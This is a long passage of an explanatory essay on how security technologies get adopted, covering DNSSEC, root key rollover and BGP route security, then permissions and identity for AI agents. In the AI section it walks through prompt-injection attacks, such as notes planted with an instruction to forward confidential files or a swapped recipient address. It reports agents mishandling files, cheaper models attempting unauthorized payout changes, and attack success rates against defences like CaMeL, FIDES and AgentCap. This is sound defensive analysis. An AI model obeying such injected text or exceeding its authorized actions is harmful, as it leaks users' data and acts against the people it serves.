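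Since 15 March 2026, CAs have had to validate DNSSEC, where a domain has it, when they make these lookups and when they read the domain's CAA record, in which the owner lists the CAs that may issue certificates for it. In the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers set rules for certificates, 25 CAs voted for the requirement, none voted against it and one abstained (*Ballot SC-085v2*, 2025). Among browser makers, Apple and Mozilla voted for it. The forum expected few problems because large CAs already validated DNSSEC and few domains had signatures to check. Another ballot, from January 2026, concerns an exception for email checks, which the forum is retiring anyway.

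The benefit of signing a domain used to depend on whether each visitor's resolver validated DNSSEC, and most did not. Now a few dozen CAs have to check on everyone's behalf. If an owner signs the domain and publishes a CAA record that names one CA and one account with it, an attacker who controls part of the network should be unable to get a certificate. This protects even visitors whose resolvers ignore DNSSEC. The requirement was also easy for the forum's members to accept, because it changed nothing for unsigned domains.

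### The root key change of October 2026

Every DNSSEC check starts from the root's key signing key, so changing that key comes closer than anything else in DNS to a flag day, when all systems must switch at once. If a validating resolver lacks the new key, it cannot verify the root zone, and its users' lookups fail. The risk falls only on those who adopted DNSSEC, because resolvers that don't validate don't use the key.

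ICANN had changed the key only once before. It planned the first change for October 2017 but postponed it for a year because data from resolvers suggested that some did not have the new key. The data turned out to be noisy, but the delay gave ICANN time to contact developers who had not updated their software. The change in 2018 caused only a few disruptions.

The plan was to replace the key every three years after that, but the pandemic disrupted the in-person ceremonies where staff handle it. ICANN then created a key in 2023 but abandoned it because the manufacturer was ending support for the hardware that stored it. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) describes the third attempt. ICANN generated the key in 2024 and published it in the root zone in January 2025, signed with the old key. Most resolvers automatically add a new root key once they have seen it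 there, correctly signed, for 30 days. By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had the new key.

The root zone switched to the new key on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that ICANN announced four days later that the change had gone as planned, though it was investigating reports that some systems had been affected. ICANN will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

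The ARPANET's operators could enforce their deadline because they controlled the switches. ICANN controls the root key but none of the resolvers, so it relied on 21 months of overlap, an automatic update and a way to measure which resolvers were ready. Even so, about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still held the key from 2010, which ICANN revoked in 2019. Some internet equipment evidently goes many years without maintenance, despite announcements.

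### RPKI checks the origin and BGPsec the whole path

In BGP, each network announces the address blocks it can deliver to, and its neighbours pass the announcement on, each adding its own number to the path. Networks traditionally accepted these announcements without checking them. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within the country by announcing some of YouTube's addresses as its own. A larger carrier passed the announcement on, and for about two hours traffic for YouTube from much of the world went to Pakistan.

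The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets the holder of an address block sign a statement naming the network that may announce it. The five regional registries that allocate addresses certify the holders, and most offer a web page where a holder can create the statement. Other networks download all the statements and check incoming announcements against them. This check, called route origin validation, classifies each announcement as valid, invalid or not covered. A network that uses it normally drops the invalid announcements and accepts the rest.

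Neither signing nor filtering in RPKI requires cooperation from every network on a path. A holder who signs a statement gets protection from every network that filters, wherever it is. Once a network starts filtering, it rejects false origins for every block that has a statement. The first adopter on either side gained little, but many of the largest carriers now filter, so a new statement takes effect across much of the internet at once. In March 2026 Osterweil showed figures from NIST's monitor in which about 61% of IPv4 blocks were valid, 38% were uncovered and under 1% were invalid.

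Origin validation doesn't stop an attacker from announcing a path that ends with the rightful network's number and falsely claiming to be that network's neighbour. The announcement passes because its origin is correct.

BGPsec, which the IETF standardised in 2017, is meant to prevent forged paths in route announcements. Each network signs the announcement before passing it on and includes the number of the network it is sending it to. The receiver can check every step, so nobody can insert a false link. But if one network on the path does not support BGPsec, the chain of signatures ends there and the announcement continues as ordinary BGP. If half of all networks adopt it independently, a path of five networks has complete signatures only 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of the time. At 90% adoption, the figure is only 59%. Routers also have to sign and check announcements as they arrive, while RPKI leaves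 the cryptography to a separate server. Almost nobody uses BGPsec outside testbeds.

### Simulations of partial deployment

Adopters would not be scattered at random, and a rollout that began with the largest carriers would cover far more paths than this arithmetic suggests. *Let the Market Drive Deployment* (Gill, Schapira and Goldberg, 2011) examined whether such a rollout could pay for itself. It simulated adoption on a map of about 37,000 networks in which internet providers earn money by carrying their customers' traffic. Networks that had adopted secure routing preferred a fully signed path to an unsigned one only when the two were equally profitable and equally long. This tie-break gave providers a reason to adopt, because signed paths would attract traffic from their rivals.

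In each round of the simulation, a provider adopted secure routing if doing so would increase its traffic by more than a set threshold, which represented the cost of adoption. Providers that adopted it also installed a simplified version at customers that carry no traffic for others. Such networks make up about 85% of the total and would only need to sign their own announcements. With ten early adopters (five of the largest carriers and five content companies) and a threshold of 5%, adoption spread to about 85% of all networks. It spread much less when the threshold was high. Gill and colleagues also found that providers could sometimes gain traffic by turning security off again.

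In *BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (2013), Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira studied how much protection path security would give if only some networks adopted it. They simulated an attacker who falsely claims a direct link to the victim, using a map of about 39,000 networks and assuming that origin validation already worked everywhere. Without any path security, traffic from about 60% of the networks still reached the victim on average, often because the true route was shorter or more profitable than the false one.

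The extra benefit of path security depended on how highly networks ranked it. In a survey of 100 network operators, 41% said they would put security third, after profit and path length, and only 10% would put it first. With security third, partial deployment could add at most about 15 percentage points to the 60%, no matter which networks adopted it. The gain is limited by downgrade attacks, in which a network that has a fully signed path to the victim switches to the attacker's unsigned path because it looks shorter or cheaper. Ranking security first would prevent this, but operators would then have to give up revenue or accept longer routes.

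The tie-breaking rule that Gill and colleagues used to make adoption easy is close to the policy under which Lychev and colleagues found little protection. A programme could therefore get most networks to adopt BGPsec and still leave many of them vulnerable to false paths. Both studies simulate routing with simplified business rules, on maps that omit many private links between networks, so their percentages are approximate. Whatever the exact figures, the downgrade problem arises whenever networks accept unsigned routes and rank security below another criterion.

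Engineers have since turned to ASPA, in which a network signs a list of its transit providers. Other networks can then reject many impossible paths without needing signatures in the route announcements. ASPA catches fewer forged paths than BGPsec would if every network used BGPsec, but it does not need an unbroken chain of adopters.

### Was DNSSEC too ambitious, or badly supported?

DNSSEC may have attempted too much. It needs five parties to act, and a mistake by one can take a domain offline. Huston calls it "half-cooked", an awkward addition to DNS that is more trouble than it is worth against a fairly obscure threat. The companies with the most DNS expertise apparently agree, since they leave their main names unsigned even though they could overcome any shortage of tools. Routing offers some support for this view, because many of the same kinds of operators deployed a limited check when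 they could have chosen a complete one.

The other reading is that incentives and tooling held DNSSEC back. The protocol is the same in .nl and .com, but a discount and registrars that signed by default made the signing rate in .nl more than ten times as high. National registries have shown that the DS update can be automated, but .com still doesn't offer this after twenty years. RPKI also had better tools from early on, with a web page instead of a chain of intermediaries, so its success does not prove that its narrower goal was what mattered. In a reply to Mastiyev, Barbara Jantzen, who works on DNSSEC automation, adds that DNSSEC has a bad image that facts alone cannot explain and that comes partly from the stories people tell about it. Jantzen argues for addressing that image while also working on better standards.

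Each reading fits the evidence for a different group of domains. Poor incentives and manual work seem to be the main obstacles for the millions of small domains, because adoption rose wherever registries removed those obstacles. The few large domains that receive most queries seem to hold back mainly because signing adds too little protection beyond TLS to justify the risk. If ICANN approves automation for .com, the share of signed domains could rise substantially while the share of protected lookups stays close to 1%. The CAs' new duty could do more to encourage large sites to sign, because it gives signing a benefit that TLS alone cannot provide.

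## Permissions for AI agents

TLS and DNSSEC can get a document to an AI agent unaltered and from the right server, but they don't protect the agent from harmful instructions inside it. Permissions can limit the damage those instructions cause. Developers can build permissions from existing login tokens, approval prompts and sandboxes, or redesign the agent so that the text it reads cannot direct its actions.

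Suppose Dana asks her AI assistant to send the quarterly report to her colleague Omar, whose address is in the notes of their last meeting. An outsider has planted a prompt injection in those notes. It could be either of two attacks, which need different defences. The first is an instruction to send an extra email that forwards other confidential files. The second lists the outsider's address as Omar's, so that the assistant sends only the email Dana asked for, but to the outsider.

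### Tokens, MCP and sandboxes

Dana's assistant uses OAuth tokens to access her documents and mail. The tokens keep it out of any account she has not connected, such as payroll. They do not stop either attack, because the task requires the assistant to read documents and send mail, and permission to send mail normally covers every recipient.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) bases its authorization rules on OAuth. A server accepts only tokens meant for it, so a malicious document server cannot use the tokens it receives to get into Dana's mail. But *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) points out that the rules do not standardise checks on the purpose of a call, the origin of its arguments or dangerous combinations of permissions. The mail server would therefore accept either malicious email. New permission designs have to work with the many MCP servers already in use.

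An operating-system sandbox limits the files and network addresses a program can reach, so it could stop the assistant from uploading the report to an unfamiliar website. But the assistant has to reach Dana's mail service, so both attacks still work.

Sandboxes matter most for coding agents, which run commands on a developer's machine. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) notes that 31% of developers used AI agents in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, and 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. OpenAI's Codex runs commands inside its sandbox without asking and interrupts the user only when a command would cross the sandbox's boundary, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Claude Code has a sandbox too, though Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance,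 because someone has to configure each new function.

### Approval prompts and habit

An approval prompt shows the user what the agent is about to do and waits for permission. It could stop both attacks if Dana reads it. She would probably notice an unexpected second email. The swapped address is harder to catch, because she asked the assistant to look up the address and may not know it herself.

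Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and in each session one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

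The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic used the results to justify replacing the prompts. But other studies also found the habit. In a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some of its actions without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others.

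*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes some repeated approvals to fatigue and time pressure, so past approvals are poor evidence of what a user wants. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. A request to run a setup script, for example, does not show what the script contains.

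Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have by default replaced routine permission prompts with a classifier, an AI check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands in a test, while the testers had missed 910 in the same set. That comparison does not measure how many safe commands the classifier would block. Before the change, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, so for many users the classifier adds a check where there was none.

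A classifier would probably block the extra email, which has nothing to do with Dana's request. The classifier would have less evidence that the swapped address is wrong, because Dana did ask the assistant to send the report.

In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempted injections succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's similar mode, 5.83% succeeded. Even without auto mode's classifier, an average of 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models. But the testers had developed these attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the new ones.

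Attackers do much better when they can adapt and try again. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's figures for coding tasks with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within a hundred. They also cite a study of twelve published defences that rely on training the model or detecting malicious text. In the original evaluations, almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

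### What agent frameworks leave unchecked

Many developers build agents with a framework, a library that passes the model's requests on to tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) audits the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All of them let the developer choose which tools an agent has (the "capability gates" of the title). By default, none of them checks whether a particular call is authorized, given its recipient, amount or account.

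A framework like this would check that Dana's assistant has an email tool and that the address is correctly formatted, then send the report to the swapped address. This would make the assistant a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler.

Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the problem with LangChain and a simulated shop. LangChain carried out a fixed request, standing in for the output of a misled model, to change the shop's payout account to an attacker's. Mellafe Zuvic then added a check that compares each argument with a list the shop's operator wrote in advance. The check blocked the same request, all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and all 29 unauthorized requests from an attacking model that could learn from each refusal.

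Developers can add such checks themselves, and the audit does not count their absence as a bug in the frameworks. The lack of checks by default matters most to developers who choose cheaper models. In tests of 27 models, cost-optimised models attempted the unauthorized action an average of 60% of the time, compared with 19% for flagship models.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Its policies also limit where the data can go. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains it with an example much like Dana's:

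1. A planning model sees Dana's request but none of her documents. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the notes, finds Omar's address in them, fetches the report and sends it to that address.
2. An interpreter, an ordinary program with no AI in it, runs the plan. It fetches the notes and stores them without showing them to the planning model.
3. To find the address, the interpreter gives the notes to a second model, which has no tools. This quarantined model can only return a value in the required format, here an email address.
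4. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. The address came from the notes, so it inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as a Python function. The policy for email might require a recipient whom Dana already trusts. If the address fails this test, the interpreter can block the email or ask her.

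In 2023, Willison proposed separating the planning model from the quarantined one. This stops the extra email, because the plan sends only one and the model that reads the injection cannot add another. It does not stop the swapped address, because changing the address does not change the plan. The CaMeL paper pointed out this gap and added the tags and policies to close it. It calls the tags capabilities, but they describe data, whereas a capability in seL4 grants access to a resource.

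### What CaMeL costs and what it leaves out

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and hundreds of versions that contain attacks. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of tasks with its guarantees in force, while an undefended agent solved 84%. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) and 2.73 times as many output tokens. It is also much slower than simple filters. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes this to writing and interpreting programs, rewriting them after errors, and making extra calls to the quarantined model.

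Stronger models reduce the loss in task success but have not eliminated it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on professional tasks that a coordinating agent delegates to four specialists. CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The team also had to describe every tool's output format in advance, because the planning model writes code to handle output it never receives.

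In their separate attack benchmark, without CaMeL, no injections succeeded against GPT-5.5, 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5, and 36.1% succeeded against the older GPT-4.1. A developer who uses the strongest models therefore sees CaMeL's drawbacks clearly but little of its benefit, much like a domain owner considering DNSSEC. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect which attacks the benchmark includes and does not show that the model is immune to stronger ones.

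CaMeL's guarantee covers an agent's actions but not the truth of what it writes. If Dana had asked for a summary of the notes, the injection could still have made the summary misleading. The guarantee also depends on her request being trustworthy, so it fails if someone tricks her into pasting malicious text into the request.

Information can also leak indirectly. Suppose a plan sends a harmless message only if the notes mention a merger. Anyone who sees whether the message arrives learns something about the notes, even though the message contains no text from them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a computer-checked analysis, shows that tags that track data but ignore such conditions don't prevent leaks in every plan. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to close this gap. The analysis also shows that a refused tool call can leak information if the attacker sees its arguments.

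The guarantee can also fail when agents delegate to each other. Suppose Dana wants a summary of the notes in her email, and her assistant passes the summary to a separate email agent as part of an ordinary message. The email agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so an injection in the summary reaches its planning model as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues carried out this kind of attack on a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL.

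Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the tags attached. In their attack benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. On the professional tasks, the change lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

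### Later designs

Several later systems also enforce permissions outside the model, but most let the agent decide what to do as it goes along. One, Progent, checks each tool call against rules about tools and their arguments. An AI model writes the rules and can update them during the task, which gives attackers something to manipulate.

Narisetty and colleagues tested that weakness in June 2026 with adaptive attacks, injections that presented a malicious action as a necessary, pre-approved step. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, for both the agent and the rules. Progent reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attacks succeeded against it 2.6% of the time. The adaptive attacks' milder wording may have made the agent less likely to obey them, so this is weak evidence that Progent would withstand a determined attacker. Progent also lowered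 task success under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small adaptive test of another tool-call checker. None of the attacks on 30 targets outside the agent's authority succeeded, and the system reduced ordinary task success by at most three points across the paper's benchmarks. But the tested version could restore some calls that its own checks had proposed blocking, so the paper's full formal guarantee does not apply to these results.

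*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a design that divides permissions among several coding agents working on one task. Before any agent opens a file, a model predicts which permissions the task needs, using only the user's request and the project's file names. Ordinary code turns the prediction into a fixed upper limit. When the main agent delegates a step, the new agent receives only some of those permissions. An agent that runs tests therefore cannot edit the source code, even if it reads malicious test output.

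The team compared CapScope with three other arrangements on five small Python repairs, with injections in five kinds of text:

| Permissions | Injected action ran | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 runs | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| Policy written for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
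| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The shared policy had to let every agent edit the source so that one agent could make the repair. CapScope avoided this, but the mean time was more than double that with no restrictions, partly because agents kept retrying actions it had blocked. The experiment used only one model, and larger projects could expose more mistakes in the predicted permissions.

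CapScope's approach could let one agent in Dana's task read the notes and another send the report. The agent that reads the notes would then be unable to send the extra email. The swapped address could still get through, because CapScope does not track where values come from.

AgentCap, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao published in November 2026, does track the source of sensitive arguments. When it approves a request, it issues a signed capability for that action. A capability to send money, for example, might last 30 seconds and work once. The policy can also require that the recipient appear in a trusted source, such as the user's own request. AgentCap would then reject the swapped address, which appears only in the notes. But it would also reject Omar's real address unless that address appeared in a trusted source, such as Dana's address book.

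On AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. Success on ordinary tasks fell by 3.1 points with GPT-4o and 7.2 points with GPT-5.4. The checks took less than 0.2 milliseconds. But Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies by hand, using the benchmark's descriptions of its tools and user tasks. Someone writing policies for a real assistant would know less about its future tasks.

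*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, a system that checks an agent's actions before they run. The agent writes its actions as programs in Scala. The compiler tracks which capabilities each part of a program can use and rejects any program that exceeds them. Secret files arrive in a wrapper, and the agent's code can process their contents only with functions that have no access to files or the network. A separate trusted model can summarise a secret file, but the summary stays wrapped too.

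Two models each went through 131 trials with injections and openly malicious requests. Neither leaked a secret with the wrapper, but without it Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in eleven. Writing Scala instead of making normal tool calls did little harm to ordinary work. Three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher on customer service tasks, while MiniMax fell from 43.3% to 41.7% on software repairs. TACIT does not stop leaks through timing, and its compiler cannot control what an outside program does once TACIT lets an agent start it.

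### Microsoft's experimental version

Microsoft released a design of this kind, called FIDES, in May 2026 as an experimental, opt-in part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). GitHub's coding agent, Copilot CLI, also has experimental, opt-in support for FIDES, but only for selected tools from GitHub's own MCP server.

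Microsoft's *Information-flow control* explains how the labels work. Each piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. A message based on several documents may go only to people who can read all of them. If Dana and Omar can read the report, and Dana, Omar and Priya can read the notes, a message that uses both may go to

{Dana, Omar} ∩ {Dana, Omar, Priya} = {Dana, Omar}

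The outsider is not in this set, so the agent cannot send the report to the swapped address without approval. The check does not depend on recognising the injection, so it would also catch an honest mistake, such as sending the report to a colleague who should not see it yet.

FIDES still depends on developers to label their data correctly. If they forget to label a tool, FIDES treats its output as trusted and public. Once untrusted text enters the agent's working context, everything after it counts as untrusted unless the developer removes that text. Microsoft's implementation can also hide the text behind a reference and let a quarantined model read it, but this adds a second model call.

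### Can one developer adopt the redesign alone?

A single developer can adopt most of these designs without waiting for mail providers or other agents. TACIT runs as an MCP server that existing agents can connect to, AgentCap sits between an agent and its MCP tools, and CapScope ran on a coding agent without changes to its internals. CaMeL is harder to add because the developer has to rebuild the agent around its planner and interpreter. In each case, the adopter's own agent gains protection immediately, so the redesign can be deployed incrementally, like software-defined networking.

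Microsoft has also made its labels backward compatible. It puts them in MCP's optional metadata fields, and software that does not understand them still works. A separate gateway can add labels for servers that do not supply them. But for each tool, someone has to describe the output format, write a function that carries labels from inputs to outputs, and write or choose a policy.

This continuing work is probably the biggest obstacle. Capsicum's adopters had to work out the needs of one program, but the developer of a general assistant has to anticipate users' requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that permissions set in advance may not suit a later situation.

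AI models can write the policies, but they make mistakes. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent's generated rules allowed 68.0% of ordinary tasks to succeed, compared with 78.4% under AgentCap's handwritten policies. In two of CapScope's test runs, the initial prediction left out a necessary permission, so the repair failed. People make mistakes too. AgentCap's policy checker found that conflicting rules in a customer service policy made it impossible to delete a customer record.

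When a policy cannot settle a request, the system usually asks the user, which can bring back the habit of approving everything. Users might pay more attention if prompts were rarer. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them but only 3% of individual permission requests, although this may also be because plans contain more to disagree with. If a redesigned assistant asked Dana only about recipients who aren't permitted to read the report, she would have more reason to read each prompt.

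Open-ended tasks remain difficult. If Dana asks her assistant to deal with everything in her inbox, it cannot plan fully before reading the messages, because they determine what it has to do. If it plans after reading them, it loses CaMeL's separation. If it asks her about every step, it loses much of its usefulness. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem in the field. For now, the redesign suits narrow, repeated tasks that combine untrusted text with powerful tools, such as paying invoices or sorting support requests. For a general assistant, a classifier is easier to adopt because nobody has to write a policy for each task, but it offers no guarantee.

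Partial adoption works well as long as every action goes through the adopter's own checks, but less well when agents delegate to agents run by other companies. If Dana's assistant keeps its labels but the next agent ignores them, that agent can again treat an injected instruction as trusted. BGPsec has a similar weakness. A company can require labels from all its own agents, but protection across companies would need a shared format and many adopters. Microsoft plans to propose such a format to the MCP community.

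## Identity and discovery for AI agents

An agent's permissions are easiest to enforce inside one company's software, but agents also deal with unfamiliar systems run by other organisations. Suppose Dana asks her AI assistant to book a room through a hotel website it has never used. The hotel needs to know who runs the assistant, whether Dana has authorised it to book, and whether its credentials have been revoked. If the hotel has its own agent, the assistant also has to find that agent and verify its identity.

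Websites mostly recognise automated visitors by their IP address or by the User-Agent, a line of text in which a program names itself. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that anyone can copy this text, and that an address rented from a cloud company reveals little about which customer is using it. A secret shared with each site would be safer, but an operator cannot arrange one with every site on the web. Many users instead give the agent their password, and NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that the site may then be unable to tell the agent from the person.

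### The choice between upgrading and switching

Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025), in *Upgrade or Switch*, ask whether the web's existing systems can meet these needs. They belong to Project NANDA, which is building an index of agents like the one they propose, so they have a stake in the answer. They compare three options:

- **Upgrade.** Engineers extend DNS and certificates. New DNS records could describe an agent, and DNS servers could push changes to resolvers instead of waiting for the next query.
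- **Switch.** Each agent gets a cryptographic identifier that doesn't depend on a domain, and a new index records where the agent currently runs. Users might also search the index by function, such as translation from English to Spanish.
- **Hybrid.** Central registries list the most critical agents, a looser federation covers the rest, and gateways connect the two.

Raskar and colleagues expect a hybrid of clean-slate and incremental approaches. They argue that agents differ in kind from websites because an agent may exist for seconds, move between machines and create its own helpers, and there may eventually be trillions of agents. They identify three main weaknesses in existing systems: slow DNS updates, slow revocation of credentials, and limited capacity for agents in the internet's addressing and routing.

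### Slow DNS updates

The paper's abstract contrasts a DNS delay of 24 to 48 hours with a need for milliseconds, but according to the main text, large providers can update records in seconds. The longer delay is a worst case, caused by consumer internet providers that keep old records too long. A domain's owner sets how long resolvers may keep a record. If the limit is 60 seconds, resolvers that respect it pick up a change within about a minute. Most software that looks up agents will probably run in data centres, where its operator can choose a resolver that respects the limit.

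The contrast also mixes the time a change takes to spread with the time a lookup takes. A nearby resolver that already has the record can answer in milliseconds. Agents that start and stop every few seconds need not cause any DNS changes. A company can point one stable name at a gateway, as large websites already do, and the gateway passes each request to whichever machine is running the agent.

The need for millisecond lookups is an assumption. Raskar and colleagues estimate that an agent takes 0.25 to 3 seconds to complete an external task, so a 20-millisecond lookup would add at most 8% to that time. They also say it is unknown whether agents will need to find and authenticate one another in 5, 50 or 500 milliseconds.

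### Slow revocation

Raskar and colleagues have a stronger case on revocation. Software that checks certificates may rely on a cached revocation list, so a revoked certificate can keep working for hours. A misbehaving agent could do a lot of damage in that time.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft without a revocation system. A thief can use a five-minute credential for at most five minutes, but the issuer has to keep replacing it. A company with a million agents would issue about 3,300 credentials a second (1,000,000 ÷ 300). Let's Encrypt, a public certificate authority, issues ten million certificates a day, or about 116 a second. Companies would therefore have to issue these credentials themselves instead of relying on public certificate authorities. Many already do this for their internal software with SPIFFE, a standard for giving programs cryptographic identities.

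Faster revocation requires either that the party checking a credential ask the issuer each time, or that the issuer notify everyone who might check it. A new index would face the same choice, and distance would also limit its speed. A signal takes about 85 milliseconds to cross 17,000 km of optical fibre, roughly the distance from London to Sydney. Raskar and colleagues describe a new index in which changes spread in milliseconds, but it could not be that fast worldwide.

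When the same company grants and checks access, existing systems can revoke it almost immediately. As soon as Dana disconnects her assistant, her mail provider can refuse its next request. Revocation is harder for the hotel site, because it has no relationship with the assistant's operator and may not learn that something has gone wrong.

### Addresses and names

AI agents don't need their own IP addresses or routes. Many websites already share one address, and a server can tell agents apart by name, such as agent1.example.com and agent2.example.com. Even agents with their own addresses wouldn't need separate routes, because networks announce addresses in blocks. A single standard IPv6 subnet contains 2⁶⁴ addresses, or about 18 billion billion. Raskar and colleagues reasonably calculate that renting a separate IPv4 address for each of a trillion agents would cost about $400 billion a month,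 and that a separate route for each would make the internet's routing tables about a million times larger.

Raskar and colleagues object that a platform that puts many agents behind its own domain controls their names, can observe their traffic and may slow it down. A company can avoid being tied to one platform by using its own domain and changing a DNS record when it moves, as companies do with websites. Dana probably has no domain, so she would still depend on her provider. Even with an independent identifier, she would need DNS. In the paper's example, the index translates the identifier into a web address, which the caller must then look up in DNS.

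DNS has two gaps that faster updates would not close. It cannot search for agents by function, and a domain certificate shows only who controls a name. Search engines filled a similar gap for websites without replacing DNS, and an index of agents could do the same. Establishing trust in an agent is harder. Raskar and colleagues want proof of an agent's code and behaviour, but someone would have to test the agent regardless of whether the results were stored in DNS or a new index. A fingerprint of the code also doesn't show how the model will react to an injected instruction.

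### Dial-up and broadband

Raskar and colleagues compare today's web to dial-up internet, which reached at most 56 kilobits a second and did not let outside machines start a connection to a home computer. They argue that broadband succeeded because engineers stopped relying on a network designed for voice calls.

But DSL, one of the first forms of broadband, ran over the same copper telephone lines, using frequencies above those of the human voice. It needed new equipment in the customer's home and at the telephone exchange. Each customer got a faster connection immediately, whether or not the neighbours switched. Websites, DNS and TCP/IP did not have to change. The precedent therefore supports replacing the part that limits performance and reusing the rest.

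The forecast is compatible with a hybrid, but it is so broad that almost any mixture of old and new systems would fulfil it. The paper's timetables are more specific and look optimistic. Raskar and colleagues allow 12 to 18 months for a worldwide rollout of IPv6 and pushed DNS updates, but IPv6 alone took three decades to reach about half of users. They allow three to five years to specify, standardise and start up a new index.

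### What exists in late 2026

DNS, TLS and OAuth are established standards. So is the general method for signing web requests, which the IETF published in 2024. The systems designed specifically for agents are less mature:

| System | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Verify an automated web request | IETF working-group draft, already in use |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) agent cards | Describe an agent and how to contact it | Published industry specification, in use |
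| Agent Name Service (ANS) and DNS-AID | Find agents through domain names | Proposals, with early implementations |
| Agent Identity Registry | Register agents in a new system | Individual draft |
| NANDA index | Find and verify agents through a new index | In development |

An individual draft is a proposal that anyone can submit to the IETF. A working-group draft is one that a working group supports as a starting point, but it can still change and is not a standard.

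### Web Bot Auth

Meunier (2025) announced the first drafts of Web Bot Auth in May 2025. Meunier works at Cloudflare, and Major, co-author of the current version, works at Google. In its usual form, the protocol works as follows:

1. The agent's operator publishes its public key at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. The agent signs its request to a website. The signature covers the website's name, the domain where the key is, and an expiry time.
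3. The website fetches the key, checks the signature and keeps a copy of the key for later requests.

The signature shows that someone with a key published on that domain signed the request. Meunier and Major stress that it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The hotel site could therefore recognise the company behind Dana's assistant, but it would need another system, such as OAuth, to check that Dana had agreed to the booking.

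The protocol does not cover delegation either. If the assistant uses a remote browser run by another company, the assistant and the browser can both sign the request. The two signatures show that the browser forwarded a request carrying the assistant's signature, but not that the assistant had authorised the browser to act for it.

The Web Bot Auth draft defines no way to revoke a key, which supports part of Raskar and colleagues' concern about revocation. An operator can remove a stolen key from its domain, but websites will accept the key until their copies expire, which takes 24 hours in the draft's example. A shorter expiry time would help, but websites would have to fetch keys more often. A website must not discard its saved key just because it cannot reach the operator's domain, since one outage could then make all the operator's agents unrecognisable.

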